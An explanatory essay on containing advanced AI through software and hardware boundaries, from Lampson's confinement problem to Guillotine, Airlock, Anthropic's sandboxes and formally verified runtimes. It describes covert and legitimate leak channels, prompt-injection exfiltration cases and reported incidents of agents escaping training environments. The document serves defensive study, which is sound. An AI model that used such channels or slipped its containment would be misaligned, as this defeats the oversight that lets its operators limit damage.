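# Software boundaries as a way to control advanced AI, and the doubts about them

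## What it means to control an AI by its architecture

Controlling an AI by its architecture means limiting what it can do through the design of the system itself, or of the software and hardware around it, so that safety does not depend on its good behaviour. An operator might run the AI on a machine with no network connection, give it access to only one folder, route its requests through a small program that blocks most of them, or build a system that only answers questions. Each measure creates a boundary, a point where software or hardware controls what the AI can read, send or change. The goal is containment, which means keeping the AI's effects inside the boundary whatever it tries to do. Older writers call this boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three terms for the same thing.

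Ordinary software limits mostly catch mistakes and keep strangers out. A boundary around advanced AI is harder to build because it has to hold whatever the system inside tries to do, including looking for a way through, and the system may be more skilled than the people who built the boundary. Many computer scientists doubt that any boundary could hold under those conditions. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites a real case in which OpenAI agents exploited a chain of software flaws, got out of their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

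### Capability control and motivation selection

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the control of AI as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one person hires another to act for them. An essay on the book, hosted by the technology-ethics institute IEET, uses the example of buying a house. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent wants the fee and may not care whether the house is good. The developer of a powerful AI is in the buyer's position, and the AI may come to understand the situation better than the developer does. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom does not think that watching the AI's behaviour will settle whether to trust it, and he sees two other families of methods.

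Capability control limits what the AI can do, whatever its aims. In boxing, the developer restricts the AI's physical means of acting or the information that flows in and out, in the extreme case to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. Stunting limits the AI with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Tripwires are tests and detectors that shut a project down when the AI exceeds some limit. Bostrom also counts incentive schemes as capability control. These place the AI in an environment where cooperating serves its goals.

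Motivation selection means trying to control an AI by shaping its goals. Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes four ways to do this. Developers can write rules into the AI directly, like Asimov's laws of robotics, or give it a procedure for working out what is right. They can also start with a mind whose motives are already decent, such as a human one, and raise its intelligence. The fourth method, "domesticity", is to build an AI that is content to act on a small scale, in a narrow setting and by few means. Most of what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI's own aims and behaviour match what people intend, is a form of motivation selection.

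The division is useful, but some designs don't fit neatly on one side of it. Danaher's standard example of domesticity is the oracle, a system whose only goal is to answer questions correctly and which is usually kept in a box as well. Its safety would come partly from the box and partly from the goal. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13* imagined a system with strong cognitive abilities that is not an agent at all. The reader thought this might count as capability control, but only given the book's background assumption that smart things are agents. Control by architecture includes these designs as well as boxes, but not attempts to train good values into a system that pursues goals of its own.

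### Where a boundary can sit

Suppose a small company sets a coding agent to work on its online shop. The agent needs the folder that holds the shop's code, a server for downloading ready-made software packages, and a payment account to rent a test machine for an afternoon. It could read the customer records stored next to the code and send them away, install a package that someone has tampered with, or spend the money on something else. The cause might be a careless user, a fault in the model, or an outsider using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the AI reads in the hope that it will obey them as if they came from its user. The cause hardly matters to the designer of a boundary. Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary and assumes that it has full control of everything inside the boundary.

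Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) produces only text. To open a file, it writes a request that names a tool and supplies the details. An ordinary program, the runtime, carries out the request, appends the result to a transcript and feeds the transcript back to the model, which writes its next request. The loop stops at a step limit or when the model signals that it has finished. Everything the agent does to the shop therefore passes through conventional software first, and a designer can put a boundary at several points along the way.

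The innermost point of control is the model's own design. The company could use a system that can only propose code changes, as text for a programmer to apply, and has no way to request a payment. Training a model to refuse suspicious payments is a different and weaker measure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that training, written instructions and automatic filters affect what an agent tends to do, but not what it is able to do. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 resisted most prompt injection attacks, but not all of them. Attackers succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt over a hundred attempts.

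Next, the runtime can check that a requested file is in the shop's folder and that a payment goes to an approved seller. Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement with an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel, which is the core program that controls the machine and access to it, and the tools to system calls, which are the requests ordinary programs make to the kernel. The comparison also reveals a weakness. In all four general-purpose agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that guarded the files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text processing would face no further barrier to the files.

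The operating system can enforce limits from outside the runtime. Sandboxes usually work this way. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which untrusted code runs with limited access to files, the network and other programs. Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, lets commands read files but only write inside the working folder, and it blocks network access unless the user allows it. Anthropic's current documentation warns that this built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but that the agent's own file tools and add-ons still run directly on the user's machine. To isolate those too, the user has to put the whole program in a container, a common kind of sandbox that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, or in something stronger. In an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% run a sandbox. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI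 Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 17% of the agent frameworks it covered had no isolation and 31% used containers.

A shared kernel is large and complicated, which is the argument for enforcing the separation in hardware. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the basic device. A special register in the processor holds a starting address and a length, and a circuit checks every memory reference against them. If the register holds 4,000 and 1,000, the running program can use only the thousand memory locations starting at address 4,000. Only the supervisor, a program that runs with a certain bit switched on, can change the register, and an ordinary program cannot switch the bit on without handing control to the supervisor in the same step. With this device and similar controls on storage and input, one computer can imitate several, each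 sealed off from the rest. Each simulated computer is a virtual machine, and the software layer that runs it and separates it from the real one is now called a hypervisor. A coding agent in a virtual machine has its own kernel, and to reach the company's real computer it would have to get through the hypervisor as well as that kernel.

The last component is the human who reads the output. A manager could approve each payment, and a programmer could read each change to the code before it goes live. Claude Code originally asked users for permission at every risky step. According to Anthropic's records, users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw.

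A boundary at any of these points also restricts the agent in a particular direction. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the agent and the host machine, which protects the company's other files, from the boundary between the agent and the network, which protects the data given to the agent and protects outsiders from the agent. A virtual machine protects the company's other files well, but it does nothing to protect the agent's data or outsiders if the connection to the package server stays open and carries whatever the agent sends.

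### Walls, doors and what everyone has to trust

Saltzer and Schroeder describe all protection as a wall around something valuable, with a door and a guard at the door. This image explains why some terms recur throughout the debate.

The trusted base is all the code, hardware and people that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. In the memory example it includes the supervisor, because a supervisor that loads the wrong numbers into the register exposes another program's memory even if nobody attacks the circuitry. Designers of modern sandboxes often state their trusted base. For *Sandlock* (2026), a tool that confines the code agents run, it consists of the machine's kernel, the tool's own supervising process and the agent runtime, and flaws in the kernel are explicitly out of scope. Excluding kernel flaws is normal practice in security and reasonable against ordinary threats, but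 it leaves open whether the sandbox would hold against an AI that is good at finding them.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder see its main merit as limiting the damage from an accident or error. Designers can also use it to decide where to put barriers. Under this rule, the coding agent can access the shop's folder and the package server, but not the customer records or the rest of the internet.

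The payment account needs finer control than allowing or denying all access. An access capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource together with the right to use it. ("Capability" here does not refer to how capable an AI is.) Saltzer and Schroeder call it a ticket, and holding one is enough to prove permission to use the resource. The company can issue the agent a ticket good for one rental, from one seller, up to twenty dollars, and keep the card number outside the sandbox so that the agent never has it and cannot leak it.

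### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of confining a program that may be working against its user is much older than coding agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called the service, on private data. A tax program that needs its user's income is one example. Designers already knew fairly well how to keep a service from reading data the customer had not given it, but Lampson worried that it could leak the data it had been given. Such a leak generally leaves no trace, whereas a service that calculates wrongly at least leaves wrong answers as evidence.

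He listed ways in which this could happen. The obvious ones are that the service remembers the data until its owner calls, writes it to a file the owner can open, or sends a message. Less obviously, the service can encode information in the amount of the bill, which the owner has to see. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes far more drastic measures. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can observe the changes in speed. This signal is noisy, but codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the machine, however small.

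Lampson sorted the paths by which a program can leak information into three kinds: storage that others can read, legitimate channels such as the bill for a service, and covert channels, which were never meant to carry information. Legitimate channels have proved as troublesome as covert ones. Anthropic reports that hidden instructions in a file led an AI agent in one of its products to send a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers. The product's network filter correctly allowed the traffic, because those servers were an approved destination. Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving a destination gives the agent access to every function it offers.

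A program that calls no other program cannot leak, but Lampson thought total isolation "quite impractical", because even innocent requests to the supervisor can carry a signal and the machine makes some of them on the program's behalf. So the customer has to trust the supervisor, which must confine every untrusted program that the service calls and block the remaining channels. These include the bill and the load on the machine. Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what goes into both, and that the supervisor slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity to match. Where that takes too many resources, one can instead limit how fast a covert channel leaks. This may offer little protection, since a channel that leaks one bit per second can send a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes.

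Optimists and pessimists about AI can both fairly cite Lampson's note. In it, he argued that a trustworthy supervisor is possible, though people sometimes remember the note as a proof that confinement fails. His argument assumes that his list of leaks is complete, but he conceded that there was unlikely to be any rigorous way of finding every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

His problem is also easier than theirs in two respects. He required a confined program to keep no memory between uses, whereas many current agents keep notes across sessions because this makes them more useful. He also counted whatever the service returned to the customer as safe, since the customer owned the data. With an AI, the customer is a person reading persuasive text, and Bostrom worried that a clever system could trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

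### Five positions and three questions

Five positions have come out of this history. Some security engineers hold that familiar tools, carefully combined and kept small, can contain even a hostile AI. Others want formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the enforcing program meets a written specification, because testing can only find the flaws that testers think of. A third group would rather build systems that cannot act on the world, or that have no goals that would lead them to. Sceptics disagree with all three groups. They include Roman Yampolskiy and the late Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and expected a much more capable mind to get out. The fifth position is that boundaries are worth having as one layer among several, because they limit damage and gain time, but should not be relied on alone.

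They disagree on three questions. The first is whether computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot decide, already rules out containment. The second is whether the code that enforces a boundary can withstand an attacker better at finding flaws than the people who wrote the code. The third is whether a boundary tight enough to be safe still lets the agent download its packages, pay its bill and get the shop working.

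## The case that security engineering can hold a hostile AI

Engineers who think a boundary can hold point out that an AI agent is a program, and that computers have run untrusted programs for decades. A browser runs code from every website its user visits, and a cloud company runs the software of rival customers on the same machine. Anthropic adds that agents may be new but still act by reading files, opening network connections and starting other programs, all of which operating systems already control. Engineers who put a boundary at those points don't have to anticipate what the agent will think of, as long as the boundary checks each request correctly.

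People who hold this view can still have a low opinion of current tools. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". The tester said that such a machine has too many parts to attack, and that even a harmless feature like a display adds more. The engineers answer that a container designed for a hostile AI could leave out most of those parts.

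### What a container would have to do

The idea of such a container goes back to *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of task. Developers test a new system to learn what it can do, but the three researchers pointed out that the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

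Their example is a very capable system that learns to play Super Mario Brothers, with a high score as its only aim. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, and the system could use one to set its score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the game's score field. But the software that passes the score to the AI may have room for larger numbers, so the system has a reason to break into that software too, and it ends up running code on a server. It has no ill will and treats each bug as part of the game. A container therefore can't depend on knowing what the AI wants.

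Babcock and colleagues treated a series of pure, deterministic function calls as the ideal. A pure function takes an input, returns an output and affects nothing else, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Each of their six requirements rules out a departure from this ideal.

The container must keep information from entering or leaving through unintended channels. This requires cutting the internet connection and also preventing the AI from signaling through the radio interference its hardware gives off, reading deleted files that are still on the disk, or storing information for itself between tests.

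A software boundary must protect logs and debugging information from tampering by the AI, so that a programmer who stops the AI and inspects its state sees the computation that actually took place.

The containment system must support reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the AI down if it explores parts of the system it has no reason to access. The AI must not be able to remove the tripwires or study them closely, even if it can examine the rest of itself.

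Results must be reproducible, so that developers who see something odd can rerun the test and get the same behaviour. Any randomness must come from a recorded starting number.

The containment system must allow a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test. The AI must therefore never have access that would let it rewrite firmware, the software built into a device, because changes to firmware survive a disk wipe.

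Finally, it must isolate tests from one another, so that two experiments on the same hardware can't exchange information.

Disconnecting a computer meets only part of the first requirement and does not protect the integrity of the logs or the hardware. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no available software met all six requirements. The closest field was the study of malware, which has different needs. They thought existing techniques combined with a few new components could meet all six.

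### Layers and their price

Babcock and colleagues did not expect any component to be flawless. They reviewed safe programming languages, physical disconnection, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines, and identified known weaknesses in each. They also worried about graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of an AI's calculations, because GPU firmware was complicated and GPUs shared memory with the host without the protections of an ordinary processor.

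One proposed solution is to nest the components. The AI runs inside a sandbox, the sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, and so on outwards, so the AI must break each layer before it can attack the next. Intrusion detectors sit in the outer layers, where the AI has trouble finding them. No single layer has to be perfect, because a break in one should set off an alarm and give the developers time to shut the AI down before it gets through the next.

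The AI's outputs are a weak point because they pass through every layer of this arrangement to reach a reader. An image could carry an attack on the software that displays it, and a message could persuade an operator to let the AI out. Babcock and colleagues therefore thought that an untrusted AI beyond a certain level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations, and that at a still higher level even its log files would need careful handling.

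Babcock and colleagues sort these restrictions by how much they burden the developer or limit the AI. Light containment takes a developer about as much effort as using a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or makes it harder to develop, and heavy containment severely reduces its performance or usefulness. Putting the off switch within reach takes almost no effort. Limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would largely stop it from talking its way out, but this counts as heavy containment because the AI would be hard to study and of little use. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016 and were all that anyone was likely to adopt, but would probably not be enough for systems able to improve themselves. Earlier writers had concentrated on heavy measures, which competing developers would have been unwilling to adopt.

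### Guillotine: new hardware for the purpose

Almost a decade later, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) proposed a detailed design for a container for a dangerous AI in *Guillotine*. Schneier explained the appeal in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), writing that many proposed AI safety policies have no robust technical means of enforcement. Guillotine is designed to hold a finished model that answers requests and may study its sandbox in order to escape.

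Mickens and colleagues consider an ordinary hypervisor inadequate because it runs on the same processor cores (the independent processing units on a chip) as the software it confines. To save time, a core stores recently used data and records of what its programs tend to do next. When the hypervisor and the confined software share a core, these stores can hold traces of both, and the software can learn things about the hypervisor that the processor's rules bar it from reading. Engineers call such a leak a side channel. Guillotine's designers want to prevent these leaks so that the model learns nothing about how its sandbox works.

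They would therefore separate the two physically. Model cores run only the AI, hypervisor cores run only the supervising software, and each kind has its own memory. No wire connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so protecting that memory from the AI doesn't require the checking circuit that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

Hypervisor cores control model cores over private wiring, and model cores cannot control them in return. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, erase the traces it has left in the processor, or cut its power. It can also lock the model's memory so that the model cannot add or change executable code after start-up. This lock is meant to stop a model from rewriting itself into something more capable, but it would also prevent a coding agent from compiling a program and running it on the same cores.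 The agent would have to send its program to another machine, which would need its own boundary.

A model core has no direct access to disks, network cards or even GPUs. To save a file, the model writes a request into a small region of memory that both sides share, and then interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request, carries it out if it is reasonable, and puts the result in the shared region. Mickens and colleagues call each of these channels a port, which is a capability the hypervisor grants for access to one particular device. Since everything passes through ports, the hypervisor can log all of the model's inputs and outputs. A separate chip limits the rate of interrupts, so the model can't overload the hypervisor with requests.

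A Guillotine hypervisor encrypts every network connection and presents a certificate, issued by an AI regulator, that identifies the connection as coming from a potentially dangerous model. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, to keep models from working together to improve themselves. This rule blocks only direct contact, so two models could still leave messages for each other on an ordinary website that both had permission to write to, unless someone noticed.

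### Operators and kill switches

Guillotine's human operators work at a control console wired directly to the hypervisor cores. From there they can monitor the traffic at every port and inspect the model's memory whenever they halt the model. A detector monitors the same information and alerts the console to suspected misbehaviour.

The console can put the model at any of six levels of isolation. At the standard level, the model works under the rules above. On probation, it faces tighter limits or more logging. When "severed", it loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that the operators can examine it. At the "offline" level, the system cuts the power and mechanically disconnects the cables in a reversible way.

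The last two levels resemble the fail-safes of nuclear plants and rockets. In "decapitation", the system damages its own cables, which people must replace by hand before the model can run again. In "immolation", it destroys the hardware and the surrounding equipment by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse.

The supervising software can tighten the isolation by itself but can never loosen it. Loosening it requires the agreement of five of the seven administrators, while any three can tighten it. To loosen its isolation, a model would therefore have to persuade five people. It would also have to persuade five to stop the administrators from tightening it, since three could still act if it persuaded only four. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if the signals stop, so a model that crashed its supervisor would shut itself down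 too.

Mickens and colleagues present Guillotine as a design, without a prototype or measurements, and building one would require new chips. Edera, a company with a commercial interest because it sells its own hypervisor, argues in *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* that sending all device traffic through hypervisor cores could severely slow an AI that exchanges huge amounts of data with its GPUs. The worry is fair, but nobody can say how large the slowdown would be without measurements.

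The detector is a more serious gap. Mickens and colleagues include it in the trusted base but do not specify how it works. The detector, the administrators and certain hypervisor faults can trigger the kill switches, so a model would set off none of them if it did harm through its permitted ports in a way that neither the detector nor the administrators recognised. Edera makes a similar point about a perfectly isolated AI that writes convincing emails.

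### Airlock: a working prototype

Engineers at Imperial College London and Microsoft have built a less drastic system, described in *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026). It puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and relies on the processor's security features to protect each machine's memory from the other and from the host computer. The engineers assume that the agent has already taken over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host may be working with the agent.

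The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. All its files and connections come from the supervisor's machine, which checks each request against the user's policy. The agent holds only fake passwords and keys, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in requests to approved destinations. Records of the agent's actions go to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The supervisor opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has stored a record of it. An agent that took over the supervisor could falsify later records but could erase only the last few seconds of earlier ones.

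Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much this slows the agent on twelve tasks, with six runs of each. The average task took 91.4 seconds, 7% longer than the 85.7 seconds for the same agent and supervisor in a single virtual machine. The agent's local work slowed by 33%, but most of the time was spent waiting for the AI model, which ran elsewhere. The ledger added another 4%. Large data transfers between the agent and its supervisor slowed the most, with speeds 51 to 70% lower.

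These figures are approximate because no processor with the necessary features was on sale, so the team had to imitate one on a small development board. They also measure only speed. The team argues from the design that Airlock would hold, but reports no trial against a hostile agent. The trusted base still includes the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's entire machine, including a Linux kernel. The guarantees don't cover physical attacks or the misuse of approved services. Even so, Airlock is good evidence that a much stronger boundary doesn't have to make an agent much slower.

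### What Anthropic does today

Most people encounter simpler containers. Anthropic describes the limits on three of its products in terms of "blast radius", the amount of damage a failure could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and gain more access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. In April 2026 it judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release.

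In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. This limits the damage Claude can do, but it also limits the range of useful work because Claude can't see the user's own files.

Claude Code has to work on the user's computer, with the user's files. When its users, mostly programmers, grew careless about permission requests, Anthropic added a sandbox that cut those requests by 84%. A tight boundary can make an agent more convenient, since nobody needs to approve actions that can do little harm.

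Cowork is meant for office workers, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask them whether a line of code was dangerous. So it chose a full virtual machine, with limits that don't depend on the user's judgement. Claude's code can reach only the folder the user selected, and the user can make the folder read-only or forbid deletions. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it could grant an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out, and later some of its add-on tools, leaving only code execution inside. It believes moving the loop had minimal effect on security, but both changes, made for reliability and convenience, increased the amount of software that must be trusted.

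Anthropic has disclosed several failures. Researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project folder run its own code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In an internal exercise, an employee fell for a phishing email and pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have helped. It also fixed a network filter that had let documents leave through an approved destination. The filter now accepts a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the virtual machine's own credentials.

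Anthropic found that in all these cases the standard components held and the parts it had built itself failed. This partly supports the engineers' case, because well-tested hypervisors and sandboxes survived two years of real use, though mostly with agents that were trying to finish a task rather than escape. The same finding counts against Guillotine, which would consist almost entirely of new parts that no attacker has tried to break. Mickens and colleagues want to make up for this with a mathematical proof that the supervising software is correct.

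### The 2016 requirements and current practice

Current products come closer to meeting the secure reset requirement than any other. A session on claude.ai leaves no files behind, and a virtual machine normally keeps the agent away from firmware. Claude Code and Cowork deliberately preserve the user's folders and the agent's notes, so they reset only partly. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction hidden in either the folders or the notes would return every time the agent started.

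Developers have closed the obvious unintended channels and narrowed some of the others. Abdollahi and colleagues concede that an agent working with the host computer could still send signals through the timing of its requests. Unintended channels can also remain between tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that when the company had its own models attack its training environment, the problems they found included communication between supposedly isolated tasks.

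Airlock's ledger comes close to meeting the 2016 paper's requirements for logs. Cowork falls well short. Its virtual machine shuts out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, so administrators can only use records they collect afterwards.

Automatic checks are now common, but they are not reliable in the 2016 sense. Claude Code can use a second AI model to approve commands, but that model misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task. OpenAI runs detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models during training, and expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

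Reproducibility has fared worst. The same phishing prompt succeeded 24 times and failed once. Abdollahi and colleagues had to average over several runs because their agent took a different number of steps each time. A developer who sees an agent do something alarming often can't reproduce the behavior to study it.

On the paper's scale of costs, Claude Code's sandbox is light, and Airlock would be light or medium if its measurements carry over to real hardware. OpenAI has moved towards the heavy end. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped much of its research until each project had stronger isolation, at what it called "great cost and delays". The new controls were meant to keep an AI off the internet even if any one component was broken, as in the layered design of 2016. They were not enough, and OpenAI paused training again in September, as Kahn (2026) reported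 in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. By late October its most advanced models in training worked with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

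## The case for boundaries that are proved rather than tested

Mickens and colleagues want Guillotine to be formally verified, a kind of proof that appeals to anyone who has to build a boundary against a system more capable than they are. Tests cover only the inputs someone tried. With formal verification, if the proof's assumptions hold, no input can make the program violate its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do, however clever the sender is. Supporters conclude that a proof about ordinary code remains reliable as AI grows more capable, while a clean testing record becomes weaker evidence that the boundary will hold.

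### Proofs written by an untrusted AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) took this idea further than most. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. They also relied on the fact that finding a proof can mean searching an enormous number of candidates, while a 300-line program can quickly check a finished one. People could therefore let an AI they distrust write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as the AI has no part in writing the checker. The program and its proof together are called proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. A computer that receives such code runs it only after checking that the proof is valid.

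Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to build this check into hardware. Graphics processors would not run AI programs that came without a proof, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without one. AI would discover the methods, write the code and search for the proofs, while people kept control of the specifications. They also expected that most of the powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, whose inner workings seemed too messy to verify. Either an AI would rewrite its own knowledge as ordinary code, or other AI tools would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it. They conceded that an AI might have to be as capable as a person before it could rewrite its own knowledge, and that some researchers think this would be too late. A boundary doesn't require this rewriting, because only the code around the network needs a proof.

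They called their plan the only guaranteed path to control. They reasoned that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate that property, and a capable adversary may find it. This argument is sound for a machine with an exact mathematical description. But people can fail to find a proof that exists, so a program without a known proof may still be safe.

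### Guaranteed safe AI and what became of it

By 2024 researchers were using the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power stations and demand affect the grid's frequency, and the specification might require the frequency to stay within a narrow band. The verifier would check a proof that the AI's commands keep it within the band, or that the chance of leaving the band is below some figure. If the model leaves out storms, a storm could push the frequency out of the band without contradicting the proof.

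The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this line of work with £59 million, in a programme first directed by David Dalrymple. *Safeguarded AI*, by his successor, Ammann, describes the original plan from early 2024. The programme would show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and this success would help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

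The plan changed within two years. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to pay specialists to develop. The agency moved £18 million from that work to open-source tools for writing models and proofs, and dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

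The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. So the technical part of the original plan went better than its designers expected, but the political part went worse. Most of the effort now goes into hardening systems that an AI might attack, although a verified firewall could also form part of a boundary around an AI.

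### A proof that never mentions the AI

Moon and Varshney (2026) make a much narrower proposal that needs no model of power grids or people. In *Containment Verification*, they prove a property of the runtime, the ordinary program that carries out an agent's requests. They compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

Moon and Varshney write their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body, which they call a havoc oracle. The procedure returns a value of a type called Action, and Dafny has to allow for every value of that type. The type is a fixed list of the kinds of request the runtime accepts, together with details such as a file name.

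Suppose the online shop's agent asks to read a file. The runtime is in some state *s*, which includes facts such as how many steps the agent has taken. It receives an action *a*, produces an event *e* and moves to a new state *s′*, which one can write as

s —(a, e)→ s′

The event might be reading a price list. If the runtime refuses the request, the event has no outside effect. A policy C(s, a, e, s′) is true when the step is acceptable. Because the policy can refer to the state, it can limit running totals, such as the money spent so far, as well as single requests.

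Many details of a real runtime make direct proof awkward, so Moon and Varshney also define a simpler abstract model of it. The model accepts the same actions but has its own states *m*, events *f* and policy P(m, a, f, m′). A relation R pairs states of the model with states of the runtime, and a relation Q pairs their events. The runtime "refines" the model if it meets three conditions.

- R1: both start in matching states, so R(m₀, s₀) holds.
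- R2: the model can match every step of the runtime. Whenever R(m, s) holds and s —(a, e)→ s′, there are an *f* and an *m′* such that m —(a, f)→ m′, R(m′, s′) and Q(f, e).
- R3: safety carries over. For every pair of steps matched in this way, P(m, a, f, m′) ⇒ C(s, a, e, s′).

The soundness theorem has two assumptions. One is that the abstract model obeys P at every step, for every possible sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The other is that the runtime refines the model. It follows that

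C(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every step i of every run of the runtime,

no matter what chose the actions.

The proof takes any run of the runtime and builds a matching run of the model. R1 provides the starting point. By R2, the model can match the runtime's first step with a step that has the same action and leaves the two in matching states, so the same argument applies to every later step. The model's run therefore contains exactly the actions the AI chose. By assumption, the model obeys P throughout, so by R3, C also holds throughout.

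The argument relies only on the fact that everything the AI sends has the type Action. A more intelligent AI can choose a better sequence of actions, but the theorem already covers all sequences, so the proof applies equally to a superintelligence and a random number generator. Nobody has to predict what the AI will do, which matters for the later question of whether undecidability rules out containment.

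The theorem applies to a deployed system only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the runtime's list of actions and appears in the proof as an event. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and the theorem does not establish it. If the agent's process can open a network connection directly or exploit a flaw in the operating system, it can act without producing an event, and the theorem, though still true, gives no protection. Claude Code's built-in sandbox has a gap of this general kind, because the agent's own file tools run outside it. To limit the damage from anything that gets around the verified runtime, Moon and Varshney recommend running a conventional sandbox underneath it.

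### The PocketFlow trial

Moon and Varshney tried their method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents. Their version accepts four types of action and enforces three limits. The agent can read files only under a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

AI models wrote the specification, the abstract model and the proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the reasoning. Moon and Varshney ran the process four times, on one agent that reads files and another that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the program. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

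An AI that can see a program may write a specification that only describes what the program already does, and any program would satisfy a specification written this way. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety rules, and let it see the code in other runs for comparison. They also added three automatic checks. The specification had to be valid Dafny, verification had to fail when they removed the substance of the proof, and it had to fail again when an AI inserted a plausible error into the proof. Every path passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof.

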